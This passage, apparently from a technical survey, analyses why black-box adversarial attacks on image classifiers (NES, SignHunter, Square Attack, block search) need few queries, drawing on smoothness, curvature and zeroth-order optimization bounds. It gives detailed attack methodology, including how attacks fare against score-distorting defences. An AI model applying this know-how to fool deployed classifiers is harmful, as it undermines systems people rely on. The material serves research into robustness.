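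With a smaller perturbation budget, more of the signs have to be right. When Moon and colleagues cut the budget from 0.05 to 0.01, the success rate of NES within 10,000 queries fell from 80.3% to 48.2%. Attacks can therefore tolerate wrong signs because the distance ratio is small, so this tolerance is not a separate reason for low query counts.

### Searching blocks from coarse to fine

Moon and colleagues also search for a corner, but they treat the task as choosing a set of values to raise by ε, with the rest lowered by ε. On ImageNet, the attack starts with an 8 × 8 grid of blocks in each colour, 192 blocks in all. It measures how much the loss rises when each block joins the set, and adds the blocks that raise it most first. It then removes any block whose removal raises the loss, splits every block into four and repeats. To save queries, it remeasures a block only when that block's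 last known gain is the highest remaining.

This shortcut is safe if the gain from adding a block never grows as the set grows, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels and a logistic loss. Adding the second pixel to an empty set raises the loss by 0.57, but adding it after the first raises the loss by 1.43. They argue that the method still works if violations are mild. On a linear loss the shortcut would be safe, because each block's gain wouldn't depend on the other blocks (own observation).

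On Inception v3, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of images, using an average of 722 queries and a median of 237. On the images that NES also solved, it averaged 376 queries, while NES averaged 1,660. In targeted attacks, it averaged 7,485 queries and NES averaged 16,284, and nearly every attack succeeded.

The median of 237 queries is little more than one for each of the 192 starting blocks. So on half of the images, the attack can have learned almost nothing about the signs of individual derivatives, and it succeeds because the sign of a large block is useful.

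A block's sign is useful only if the derivatives inside it tend to have the same sign. Each of the 192 blocks covers about 1,400 values. If their derivatives were independent, choosing the best sign for every block would achieve only 2.7% of the largest possible rise. An average correlation of 0.01 between derivatives within a block would increase this to about 10% (own calculation). The attack relies on the same spatial smoothness as tiling and low-frequency search.

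SignHunter may also rely on smoothness, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that it uses no prior knowledge about images. Its pseudocode draws the starting signs at random but gives all ones as an example. They attribute its speed on an artificial loss to most of the derivatives sharing a sign, which helps only if the starting signs are equal. By query 579, the attack has finished testing 256 blocks of about 1,048 values each. If the image is stored row by row, with the three colours of each pixel side by side, one row holds 897 values. Starting from equal signs, SignHunter would then be searching among horizontal stripes about one pixel high (own observation). If the starting signs were random, each block would be a random pattern and the search would not use smoothness.

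### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of a fixed grid. The attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set at random to +ε or −ε in every colour. At each step it picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour, sets the square to those values, and keeps the result if the loss improves. The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and again at later intervals.

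The attack used 1,000 images for each of the three ImageNet networks in the table, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means that the starting stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. In a separate comparison, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022, *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries*) found that with fewer than 10 queries per image, Square Attack fooled a VGG-16 on 38.2% of images and SignHunter fooled it on 3.4%. Random stripes one pixel wide contain every horizontal frequency equally (own observation), so they aren't a low-frequency pattern. They are better described as a direction that works on many images and takes no queries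 to find.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the use of squares by looking at the first convolutional layer. A filter covers a small window of the image, and its output can change most when the perturbation fills the whole window. Among all shapes with the same area, a square contains the most complete windows. For 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 × 18 strip contains none (own calculation). Randomly scattered pixels would rarely fill a complete window.

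The argument gives an upper limit on how much a filter's output can change, which is reached only when the signs inside the window match the signs of the filter's weights. If the weights add up to zero, as in an edge detector, a uniform square changes the filter's output only along the square's border (own observation). The argument therefore supports changing pixels that are close together, but not giving all the changes the same sign.

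To justify using the same sign throughout a block, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that neighbouring derivatives are often similar. They consider an h × h block of values in which every derivative is the same. Changing all the values in the same direction alters the loss in proportion to h², while changing them with independent random signs alters it in proportion to h because the effects mostly cancel.

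### Scattered pixels against squares

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both ideas on ResNet-50 by changing one feature of the attack at a time. In the scattered versions, each step changed as many pixels as the square would have contained, but at random positions across the image. Every version in the table started from vertical stripes and succeeded on all images.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Average queries | Median queries |
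|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | independent | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all colours | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | 73 | 11 |

Giving groups of pixels the same sign in each colour cut the average by a factor of 1.2 when the pixels were scattered and by 2.1 when they formed a square (own arithmetic). Having fewer signs to choose should help about equally in both cases, so the larger benefit for squares suggests that neighbouring derivatives tend to share a sign.

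Grouping the pixels also helped when their signs were independent, reducing the average number of queries from 401 to 153. Similarity between neighbouring derivatives can't explain this reduction, because it has no benefit when the signs are independent. On a linear loss, a single random change with independent signs would do no better on average in a square than in scattered pixels (own derivation). The convolution argument may explain the reduction, or a new square may disturb fewer of the useful changes the attack has already made elsewhere.

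Coordinated signs also help in the ℓ2 version, where signs alone don't determine the best step and the ℓ∞ argument for corners doesn't apply. When Andriushchenko and colleagues gave every value in a patch an independent sign, the average number of queries rose from 616 to 1,050 and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%.

Grouping the pixels and coordinating their signs together reduce the number of queries by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet-50. Even the scattered version with independent signs needed far fewer queries than NES. When it also started from random signs instead of stripes, which removes all spatial structure from the search, it averaged 393 queries. This is 3.6 times fewer than the 1,406 that Dashtbani and colleagues measured for NES under the same budget and cap. The two sets of results seem comparable, since their average for Square Attack was almost identical to the one here. The saving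 is larger than the twofold saving that a linear loss with unrelated derivatives would allow (own arithmetic).

This part of the saving may come from where the attacks query. The random search tests a full-size change with every query, so unlike NES, it doesn't need a local slope to stay accurate over a long distance. NES may also waste queries because it fixes its step size and the number of probes per step.

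Results on MNIST suggest that NES isn't always limited by the difficulty of measuring the gradient. In Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's tests, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, SignHunter fooled the network on every image after an average of 11 queries. NES failed on 63% of images, even with up to 10,000 queries for each. An MNIST image has 784 values, so 10,000 queries would be enough to measure the entire gradient 12 times, one value at a time (own arithmetic).

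## Smoothness and near-linearity of the loss

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at only one point, so an attacker who knows it exactly can still fail. The smoother the loss, the farther from that point the slope remains a good guide. On a smooth loss, an attacker can measure slopes with large probes, take long steps, and reuse gradient estimates from earlier steps.

### Lipschitz gradients, curvature and local linearity

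A loss has Lipschitz gradients if some constant M satisfies

‖∇L(x′) − ∇L(x)‖ ≤ M‖x′ − x‖

for all images x and x′. This is the smoothness constant from the convergence bounds, with a new letter to keep it apart from the loss L. Curvature describes how fast the slope changes along one particular direction. For a direction u of length 1 it equals uᵀHu, where the Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. No direction at any point can have a curvature larger than M.

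Local linearity means the gradient is nearly constant within some radius of the image. A loss can have this property without Lipschitz gradients. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient of such a network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no M satisfies the inequality at very small distances. But if each jump is tiny, the gradient still changes little over a longer distance.

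### Larger probes and longer steps

Suppose the loss along some direction is 1 + 2t + 10t², where t is the distance moved, so the true slope at the image is 2. A one-sided finite difference with a probe of 0.1 gives (1.3 − 1)/0.1 = 3, which is too high by 1 because of the curvature. NES queries both sides of the image, and (1.3 − 0.9)/0.2 gives exactly 2. Constant curvature cancels in a two-sided difference, so NES's slope estimates are wrong only to the extent that the curvature changes over the length of the probe.

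Suppose the classifier rounds its scores so that the attacker sees the loss to only two decimals. With a probe of 0.001, both queries return 1.00 and the measured slope is zero. With a probe of 0.1, the measured slope is still 2. The attacker therefore wants large probes, but can use them only if the loss is smooth.

Smoothness also limits how badly a step can go wrong. A step of length t with alignment ρ raises the loss by at least

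ρt‖g‖ − Mt²/2

which is positive as long as t is less than 2ρ‖g‖/M. The guaranteed step length shrinks in proportion to ρ, so an attacker with an alignment of 0.01 can safely move only a hundredth as far as one who knows the gradient.

This guarantee assumes the largest curvature along every step. A poor gradient estimate is mostly random noise, and a random direction has the average curvature of all d directions. If 100 of Inception v3's 268,203 input directions had curvature M and the rest had none, the average would be M/2,682 (own arithmetic). Curvature would then barely reduce the progress made by a step in a nearly random direction. Bounds based on Hessian eigenvalues account for this difference between the largest and average curvature.

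### Smoothness does not remove the dimension

Smoothness can't explain why n can be so much smaller than d. A linear loss is as smooth as a loss can be, because its gradient never changes, but recovering that gradient exactly still takes d slopes. The limit of √(n/d) on the average alignment also came from a game with a linear loss. The estimate n ≈ d(r/ε)² is much smaller than d when the distance ratio r/ε is small, but it holds only if the loss is smooth.

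On a smooth loss, measurements from earlier steps stay useful. If the loss is linear, T steps with m slopes each give the same alignment as one estimate from all Tm slopes. If the gradient changed completely after every step, the earlier measurements would be useless, and the alignment would stay near √(m/d) however long the attack ran. For NES under the ℓ∞ budget, with 50 slopes per step on Inception v3, that would be 0.014 (own arithmetic).

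### How fast the gradient changes during an attack

Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive NES steps, which corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. If each step turned the gradient by that angle in a direction unrelated to the earlier turns, the cosine with the original gradient would fall to 0.35 after ten steps and 0.17 after 17, the average length of a successful ℓ∞ attack (own calculation). The gradient probably changes more slowly than that over a whole attack, because successive gradients remained significantly correlated even when a single step was as long as the typical ℓ2 budget of 4.0.

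This test doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks. In the paper's ℓ∞ experiments, NES moved every value by 0.01 at each step, an ℓ2 length of 5.2 (own arithmetic), which is longer than the largest step tested. The tested steps also followed NES's estimates, so their directions were almost random. They show that the gradient persists after random movement, but a step along the gradient could change it much more.

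### The time prior

The time prior is an attempt to exploit this correlation. Instead of estimating each gradient from nothing, the attack keeps a running guess v. At each step it draws a random vector u and queries the image at two points, one displaced along v + δu and the other along v − δu. If the first gives a higher loss, the attack shifts v towards u; otherwise, it shifts v away. In the ℓ2 version the update is

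v ← v + η · [ L(x + h(v + δu)) − L(x + h(v − δu)) ] / (hδ) · u

where h sets the size of the probe, δ the amount of exploration and η the speed of learning. The image then moves a short distance along v, and v carries over to the next step.

On the images that NES also solved, the time prior reduced queries by 30% under the ℓ∞ budget (from 1,735 to 1,214) and by 18% under the ℓ2 budget (from 2,938 to 2,421). These savings are small compared with the gap between whole attacks and value-by-value estimation, and gradient memory may not have caused all of them.

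On a linear loss the time prior should save no queries, because the perturbed image already stores NES's old estimates as the sum of its past steps (own observation). The prior can help only where NES loses some of that information or uses it badly. Under the ℓ2 budget, NES took steps of length 0.3 in almost perpendicular directions, so it needed about 178 steps, or 1,780 queries, to get 4.0 away from the original image and use its full budget (own arithmetic). Under the ℓ∞ budget, a value reaches its limit after five net moves in one direction, and clipping then discards any further evidence for that sign. The prior avoids both problems by keeping a running guess.

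The attack with the time prior also moves the image more often, after every two queries, which comes to about 607 steps in an average ℓ∞ attack, compared with about 17 for NES (own arithmetic). More frequent steps would help on a curved loss even without better gradient estimates. Isolating the effect of the time prior would require comparing attacks with and without it at the same number of queries per step.

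### Conditions on the curvature

The rule that a random k-dimensional subspace contains adversarial perturbations of length √(d/k)·r is exact only for flat boundaries. A boundary with curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κt²/2 over a distance t. At t = √(d/k)·r, this is small compared with r only if κr is well below 2k/d (own derivation).

Fawzi and colleagues prove a rigorous version. They define κ by fitting balls against the boundary between two classes, on either side, without crossing it. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that fits, and κ is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. Their theorem requires

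κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) · k/d

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as k grows. For a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, the smallest ball must have a radius of at least 500r. For a single random direction on a 224 × 224 photograph, it must be more than 750,000r (own arithmetic). The condition applies only to boundaries between pairs of classes, and only to classes near enough to matter. It therefore permits the sharp corners where three classes meet.

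Nobody has checked this condition directly on a large network, because κ depends on the worst point of the boundary and is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. Each slice contained the shortest adversarial perturbation and a random direction, and the boundaries looked almost flat except at the corners. In one case the curvature measured in the slice met the condition even for k = d/1,000. But if the boundary curves strongly in only a few directions, a slice along a random direction will usually miss them.

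Dohmatob and colleagues place their conditions on the gradient instead. In the Lipschitz case, their fooling-rate bound holds for budgets up to αβ/M, where α measures the subspace's alignment with the gradient and β is a lower limit on the gradient's length. A more general form of the bound stops improving beyond that budget because the attacker may have moved too far for the original slope to apply.

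Their other case is local flatness, in which the gradient changes by at most θ within a radius R. A perturbation of length ε then reaches the boundary if the margin is at most

(α − θ/β) · ε

The theorem as printed has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of the bracket, which leaves out a factor α (own derivation). The factor is necessary because, on a linear classifier, an attacker confined to a direction with alignment 0.1 needs a perturbation ten times the margin (own observation).

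For this bound to guarantee anything, θ/β must be smaller than α. With an alignment of 0.1, the gradient must therefore change by less than a tenth of its length. A turn of 26 degrees changes it by at least 44%, so a single NES step on Inception v3 can break the condition (own calculation). The attacks still work because the theorem covers the worst case, in which the change in the gradient points directly against the attacker's perturbation. If the gradient changes in directions unrelated to the perturbation, the attacker keeps about nine-tenths of the original slope.

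### Proofs for random networks

For networks with random weights, researchers have proved near-linearity instead of assuming it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x)

The weight vectors wᵢ are random with length about 1, each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, ψ is the activation function, and the input x has length √d. The sign of f is the predicted class.

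With high probability, both f(x) and the length of its gradient are of order 1, so if f is close to linear, a step of constant length along the gradient is enough to change the sign of f(x). For smooth activation functions, the largest curvature is of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient barely changes over such a step. The step is about √d times shorter than the input, or roughly 0.2% of its length when d is 268,203 (own arithmetic).

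For ReLU units, the proof counts how many units switch on or off. If the input moves a distance of 1 in a fixed direction at that dimension, about 0.06% of the units switch, and the gradient changes by about 3.5% of its length (own calculation). The theorem requires somewhat more hidden units than input values, but not exponentially many. Bubeck and colleagues add that a step along Σ aᵢwᵢ, which doesn't depend on the input, would also work. That vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with every gradient (own calculation), so near-linearity and shared gradient directions occur together in this model.

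The experiments used 100 random inputs on each of 100 random networks. With one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output in every case once the input and the hidden layer both had more than about 50 dimensions. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but had to be larger. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the two-layer result to a wider class of activation functions.

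Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove the result for any fixed number of ReLU layers. They track how a small ball around the input spreads through the network, and the narrowest layer so far determines how much the gradient can vary. The result doesn't hold for unlimited depth, because if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function and is unlikely to have adversarial examples.

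These theorems hold asymptotically and don't cover real image sizes. The multi-layer proof assumes that every layer, including the input, has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) dimensions, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers and d_max the largest dimension. Unless the unspecified constant C is well below 1, no network with photograph-sized inputs comes close to meeting this requirement (own arithmetic). In the experiments, the effect appears in far smaller networks, which suggests that the size requirement is a weakness of the proof.

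A more serious limitation is that Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Gradient measurements on Inception v3 suggest that they become less so. In the two-layer ReLU model, the gradients before and after moving the input by 5% of its length have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (own calculation). On Inception v3, the similarity was typically 0.9 after a single NES step. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in depth and design.

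### Which directions curve, and what adversarial training changes

As long as no ReLU unit switches, the network's raw outputs are linear in the image. All the curvature in the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, then comes from converting those outputs into probabilities. With 1,000 classes, the loss can therefore curve in at most 999 independent directions out of 268,203 (own derivation). Over longer distances, units can switch and add curvature in other directions.

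Two sets of slices through the decision boundary are consistent with this account. Fawzi and colleagues saw little curvature along random directions, whereas the 2017 study of universal perturbations found strong curvature along the directions of those perturbations. Neither study reports how many directions are strongly curved in a trained ImageNet network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. They then trained networks without adversarial examples, penalizing curvature directly, and these networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

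Curvature in the loss can reduce robustness by bringing the class boundary closer to the image. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to change the class, and its initial slope along the gradient is 1. If the loss is linear, the boundary is at distance r = 1. With a curvature of 4, the loss rises by t + 2t² over a distance t, so the boundary is at r = 0.5 (own example). Removing that curvature doubles r, which by the linear estimate quadruples the number of slopes the attacker needs.

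The distance ratio matters more than smoothness in explaining low query counts. If smoothness were the main reason, adversarially trained networks should be the easiest targets, because they are smoother than undefended ones, but they are harder to attack.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent a common problem in adversarial training, where a network becomes less robust on new images as training continues. But this is the curvature of a single unit's response, and the loss can curve quite differently as the image changes.

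### Flat and jagged losses

Some defences make the gradients of the loss near an image uninformative, even though adversarial examples remain close by. This is called gradient obfuscation. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against one-step attacks resisted those attacks but were still vulnerable to attacks with several steps, and they cite research linking this to gradient obfuscation.

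A loss can be flat because the network is very confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 20 in the raw outputs. Its probability is then about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a classifier that returns six decimals reports as 1.000000. The reported score doesn't change until the lead falls to about 14.5 (own calculation). NES's small probes would all return the same number, while a full-size change to the image might reduce the lead enough to change the score. This could be why NES failed on most MNIST images, while SignHunter, which probes at the full budget, succeeded on all of them.

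A jagged loss adds errors to the slopes. If each returned loss contains an independent random error of typical size A, and NES uses probes of size σ, the number of slopes it needs grows by a factor of

1 + A² / (2σ²‖g‖²)

If A is ten times σ‖g‖, the attack needs to measure 51 times as many slopes (own derivation). Making the probes ten times larger reduces the factor to 1.5, provided the underlying loss is smooth enough for them to stay accurate. Random search with full-size changes already has this protection. It fails only when the errors are about as large as the rise in loss from a whole change, which is more likely late in an attack, when the changes are small.

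The defence that Javeri and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 distorts the returned scores, so it can raise the number of queries without moving the network's decision boundary farther from the image. The average number of queries in successful attacks fell, but the average over all attacks rose from about 118 to about 696 if each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the cap in those tests (own arithmetic).

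## Bounds that replace the input dimension with a measure of structure

Worst-case bounds depend on the input dimension d because they cover functions that vary in every direction. Theorists have replaced d with a smaller number in bounds for narrower classes of functions. Some of these bounds assume that only a few derivatives are non-zero, and others assume that the function curves strongly in only a few directions. Papers on both kinds of bound cite adversarial attacks as an application. A bound can explain low query counts only if image classifiers meet its assumptions and it applies to the number of queries an attack needs.

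### Finding a few non-zero derivatives

Suppose an image has eight values and the attacker knows that exactly one derivative is non-zero. Four slopes are then enough to find it:

| Direction of the probe | Slope |
|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | 3 |
| + + + + − − − − | −3 |
| + + − − + + − − | 3 |
| + − + − + − + − | −3 |

The first slope shows that the derivative is 3. The second is negative, so the derivative belongs to one of the last four values. The third narrows it to the fifth or sixth value, and the fourth to the sixth. Doubling the number of values adds one slope, so a photograph with 150,528 values would require 19 (own example).

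When several derivatives are non-zero, their contributions to each slope overlap, so the attacker needs more probes and an algorithm to separate them. In *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2017) measured slopes along random patterns of +1 and −1. They then used the Lasso to find a gradient that fits these slopes while keeping the sum of its absolute entries small. If at most s₀ derivatives are non-zero, order s₀² log d queries guarantee a small error in every entry. Different derivatives may be non-zero at different points, but the function must be convex and the search unconstrained. For a 224 × 224 photograph, s₀² log d exceeds d once s₀ passes 112, even with a constant factor of 1 (own arithmetic).

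*Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) reduced the requirement. Its method measures about s₀ log(d/s₀) slopes and fits a gradient to them with a greedy algorithm that keeps only the s₀ largest entries. For convex functions, it comes within δ of the minimum after order s₀ log(d)/δ queries. For non-convex functions, it finds a point with a gradient of length δ after order s₀ log(d)/δ² queries. The dimension d appears only inside the logarithm. Both papers also assume that the absolute second derivatives have a small sum, which limits the error from curvature when a probe changes every value at once.

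ZORO can also handle a perturbation budget. It minimizes the sum of an unknown function and a known one, and the user can set the known function to zero inside the budget and infinity outside it. The theorems that cover this case require exactly sparse gradients.

### Image gradients are not sparse enough

If the loss is linear, an attacker needs only one exact gradient. NES averaged 1,397 queries on ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ budget. With that many queries, ZORO could recover a gradient with about 210 non-zero derivatives out of 150,528, assuming the constant in its query formula is 1 (own arithmetic). Recovering a gradient with more non-zero derivatives exactly would take more queries than the average NES attack. Real gradients appear to have far more, since Ilyas and colleagues found no sparsity in Inception v3's gradients.

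For unconstrained convex problems, ZORO also has a guarantee under a weaker assumption called compressibility. Every derivative may be non-zero, but the i-th largest can be at most i^(−1/p) times the length of the gradient, for some p between 0 and 1. This is still a strong condition, because it implies that the 100 largest derivatives account for at least 99% of the gradient's squared length, however many values the image has. If the derivatives with respect to an Inception v3 input followed a Gaussian distribution, the 100 largest would account for only about 0.5% (own calculation).

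Cai and colleagues nevertheless describe the gradients in ImageNet attacks as highly compressible. They sorted the gradient's components at 100 random points and plotted how quickly the values fell, but they calculated each gradient only within a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions. If the axes of that subspace were random directions, the components would look roughly Gaussian for almost any gradient (own observation). Even among 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers, the largest is about 25 times the size of the 900th. Ilyas and colleagues' test on 5,000 full gradients is better evidence.

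NES doesn't identify the non-zero derivatives, but it might still benefit from sparsity. *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Balasubramanian and Ghadimi, 2018) studies gradient steps estimated from random Gaussian probes under the same sparsity assumption, for convex and non-convex functions without constraints. Cai and colleagues say that an earlier proof of this kind of benefit is flawed, and that the result holds only if the same derivatives are non-zero at every point. In that case the function doesn't depend on the other inputs, and there is no limit on how far they can move, so noise in their estimated derivatives does no harm (own observation). Bounds based on the Hessian extend this idea to directions in which the function barely curves.

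### Why the trace of the Hessian appears

Let f be a convex quadratic function with Hessian H, and let ĝ = (g·u)u be the gradient estimate from one random Gaussian direction u. A step of size η then changes f to exactly

f(x − ηĝ) = f(x) − η g·ĝ + (η²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

The last term limits the step length. The standard analysis assumes the largest curvature L in every direction, so the average of ĝᵀHĝ can be as large as about dL‖g‖². But the curvature along a mostly random ĝ is only about the average curvature.

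Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, calculated the average without this assumption:

average of ĝᵀHĝ = tr(H)‖g‖² + 2gᵀHg ≤ 3 tr(H)‖g‖²

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. If 100 directions out of 150,528 have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 0, the trace is 100, while dL is 150,528. The best step is then about 1,500 times as long as the standard analysis allows, and the guaranteed progress per step grows by the same factor (own arithmetic).

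To cover functions whose Hessian changes from point to point, they define the effective dimension as

ED_α = sup over x of Σᵢ σᵢ(∇²f(x))^α

where σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value of the Hessian, meaning the absolute value of an eigenvalue. The supremum takes the worst point in the whole space. The exponent α depends on the algorithm. It is 1 for the random-direction method of Nesterov and Spokoiny, and 1/2 for a new accelerated method. No singular value exceeds L, so ED_α is at most dL^α. Despite its name, ED₁ isn't a count of directions, because it grows with the size of the curvature. The number comparable with d is ED₁/L (own observation).

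For quadratic functions, these are the orders of the number of queries needed to come within δ of the minimum, leaving out the starting distance and other logarithmic factors:

| Function and method | Older bound | Bound with ED |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, plain | dL/δ | ED₁/δ |
| Strongly convex, plain | (dL/μ) · log(1/δ) | (ED₁/μ) · log(1/δ) |
| Strongly convex, accelerated | d√(L/μ) · log(1/δ) | (ED_1/2/√μ) · log(1/δ) |

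In the strongly convex case, the new bounds can't fall below d. Every eigenvalue is at least μ, so the trace is at least dμ and ED₁/μ is at least d. By the same argument, ED_1/2/√μ is at least d (own derivation). With the theorem's constants for the plain method, it takes at least 16.6 million steps to guarantee that the gap shrinks a hundredfold for a 224 × 224 photograph (own arithmetic). The new bounds are still an improvement because a few steep directions no longer determine the step count for all d directions. Only the bound for functions without strong convexity can be much smaller than d.

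### How quickly the curvature has to fall

Yue and colleagues also calculated the effective dimension when the singular values follow a power law. If σᵢ is at most C/i^β at every point, then

- for αβ > 1, ED_α ≤ 2^(αβ−1) · C^α / (αβ − 1)
- for αβ = 1, ED_α ≤ C^α · log(2d + 1)
- for αβ < 1, ED_α ≤ C^α · (d + 1)^(1−αβ) / (1 − αβ)

The first bound doesn't depend on d at all. With C = 1 and the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph, the formulas give:

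| Decay exponent β | Limit on ED₁ | Limit on ED_1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 776 |
| 1/2 | 776 | 10,190 |
| no decay | 150,528 | 150,528 |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

Even slow decay makes ED₁ much smaller than d. With β = 1/2, the hundredth direction still has a tenth of the largest curvature, but ED₁ is at most 776, about 194 times smaller than d. The accelerated method needs faster decay for the same benefit, because taking square roots gives the small singular values more weight.

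In linear regression, the effective dimension can be small without any assumption about decay. The function is an average of terms, each of which depends on the unknowns through a single data vector. If each data vector has length at most 1 and each term has a second derivative of at most 1, the trace is at most 1 regardless of the number of unknowns.

### The dimension returns for general functions

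A network's loss isn't quadratic. For general non-convex functions, Yue and colleagues aim for a point where the gradient has length at most δ and the function doesn't curve strongly downwards in any direction. If we treat the other constants as 1 and ignore logarithms, their bound is

ED_1/2 · δ^(−7/4) + d · δ^(−3/2)

and the best earlier bound is d · δ^(−7/4). The second term of the new bound is still proportional to d. It arises because the algorithm repeatedly minimizes a quadratic approximation, to which it adds a little curvature in every direction. The approximation becomes strongly convex, and as with any strongly convex quadratic, the bound for minimizing it can't fall below d (own derivation).

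The term with d is smaller only if δ is below (ED_1/2/d)⁴, which for the table's value of 776 is a gradient length below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At δ = 0.1, the new bound is 4.8 million queries and the earlier one 8.5 million, so the improvement is less than twofold (own arithmetic). A smaller effective dimension would hardly lower the new bound, since the term with d already makes up 99% of it. Attacks don't need high accuracy, and at low accuracy the general theorem depends on d almost as much as the bounds it improves on.

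### Curvature with respect to the image

Yue and colleagues motivate their analysis by pointing out that a few hundred steps of the random-direction method are enough to find an adversarial image. But the two spectra they present as evidence of rapid decay come from training problems, not attacks. One shows the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix of the MNIST images, which are also those of the Hessian in a linear regression on that data. The other, from earlier work, shows the eigenvalues of the Hessian of a three-layer network's training loss with respect to its weights. An attack changes the image while the weights stay fixed, so the relevant matrix contains second derivatives with respect to pixel values.

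That matrix may well have a small effective dimension. Between ReLU switches it has at most 999 curved directions, so its trace there is at most 999L. For a 224 × 224 photograph, this is at least 150 times smaller than dL (own arithmetic). But ED_α is defined by the worst point anywhere in the space, so a favourable Hessian near one image isn't enough to keep it small. Yue and colleagues mention that a local version is possible.

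Between switches, the usual loss is also a convex function of the image, so its slope increases as the attacker moves uphill, and the curvature helps the attack. ED_α counts this curvature as a difficulty because it uses the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Yue and colleagues suggest that counting only the positive eigenvalues of the minimized function's Hessian might be enough. An attacker minimizes the negative of the loss, whose Hessian has no positive eigenvalues between switches, so the effective dimension there would be zero by that measure (own observation).

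### A small effective dimension does not make a bounded attack cheap

For a linear loss, the Hessian is zero, and so is ED_α for every α. Yet an attacker using random probes and an ℓ2 budget still needs about d(r/ε)² slopes. The two results are compatible because Yue and colleagues consider unconstrained problems, where a step can be any length.

If the perturbation could be any length, one slope would be enough to attack a linear classifier. The attacker would pick a random direction, measure whether the loss rises or falls along it, and move the right way until the class changed. The direction's alignment with the gradient would be about 1/√d, so the image would have to move a distance of about √d · r. For a 224 × 224 photograph with r = 0.4, that is about 155. The photograph itself has a length of at most 388 when its values lie between 0 and 1, so noise of this size would obscure it (own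 arithmetic). The budget of 4.0 raises the number of slopes needed from one to 1,505.

The same problem arises when the loss has some curvature. Suppose a linear two-class classifier has weights w, and the attacker uses the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−w·x)). The loss curves only along w, and the trace of its Hessian is at most ‖w‖²/4 for any number of pixels. Applying any increasing function to w·x does not move the decision boundary, so the attacker still needs the same alignment to cross it within the budget (own derivation).

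Without a constraint, noise in flat directions does no harm because it doesn't change the function. Under an ℓ2 budget, that noise takes up length the attacker could have used to move along the gradient. The trace measures only the effect of curvature, so the budget makes the input dimension matter again.

A small trace does help to explain why the linear estimate can work on a curved loss. If an attacker moves the full budget ε in an estimated direction with alignment ρ, the average rise to second order is about

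ρε‖g‖ + (ε²/2) · ( tr(H)/d + ρ²κ )

where H is now the Hessian of the loss itself and κ is the curvature along the gradient. With ε = 4.0, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the first term is 0.4. If 999 directions, including the gradient, have curvature 1 and the rest have none, the second term is 0.13. If every direction had curvature 1, it would be 8, twenty times the linear term (own derivation). The linear estimate is therefore roughly right in the first case and useless in the second, although the largest curvature is the same.

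### Low effective rank in language-model training

Fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained network to a new task, has no norm budget for the change in the weights. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used MeZO to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion weights. At each step, MeZO measures the slope of the training loss along one random direction in the space of weights. On a model with 13 billion weights, it came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or did better, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used by ordinary fine-tuning, while the standard analysis allows a slowdown of 13 billion times (own arithmetic). The two methods used different optimizers, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

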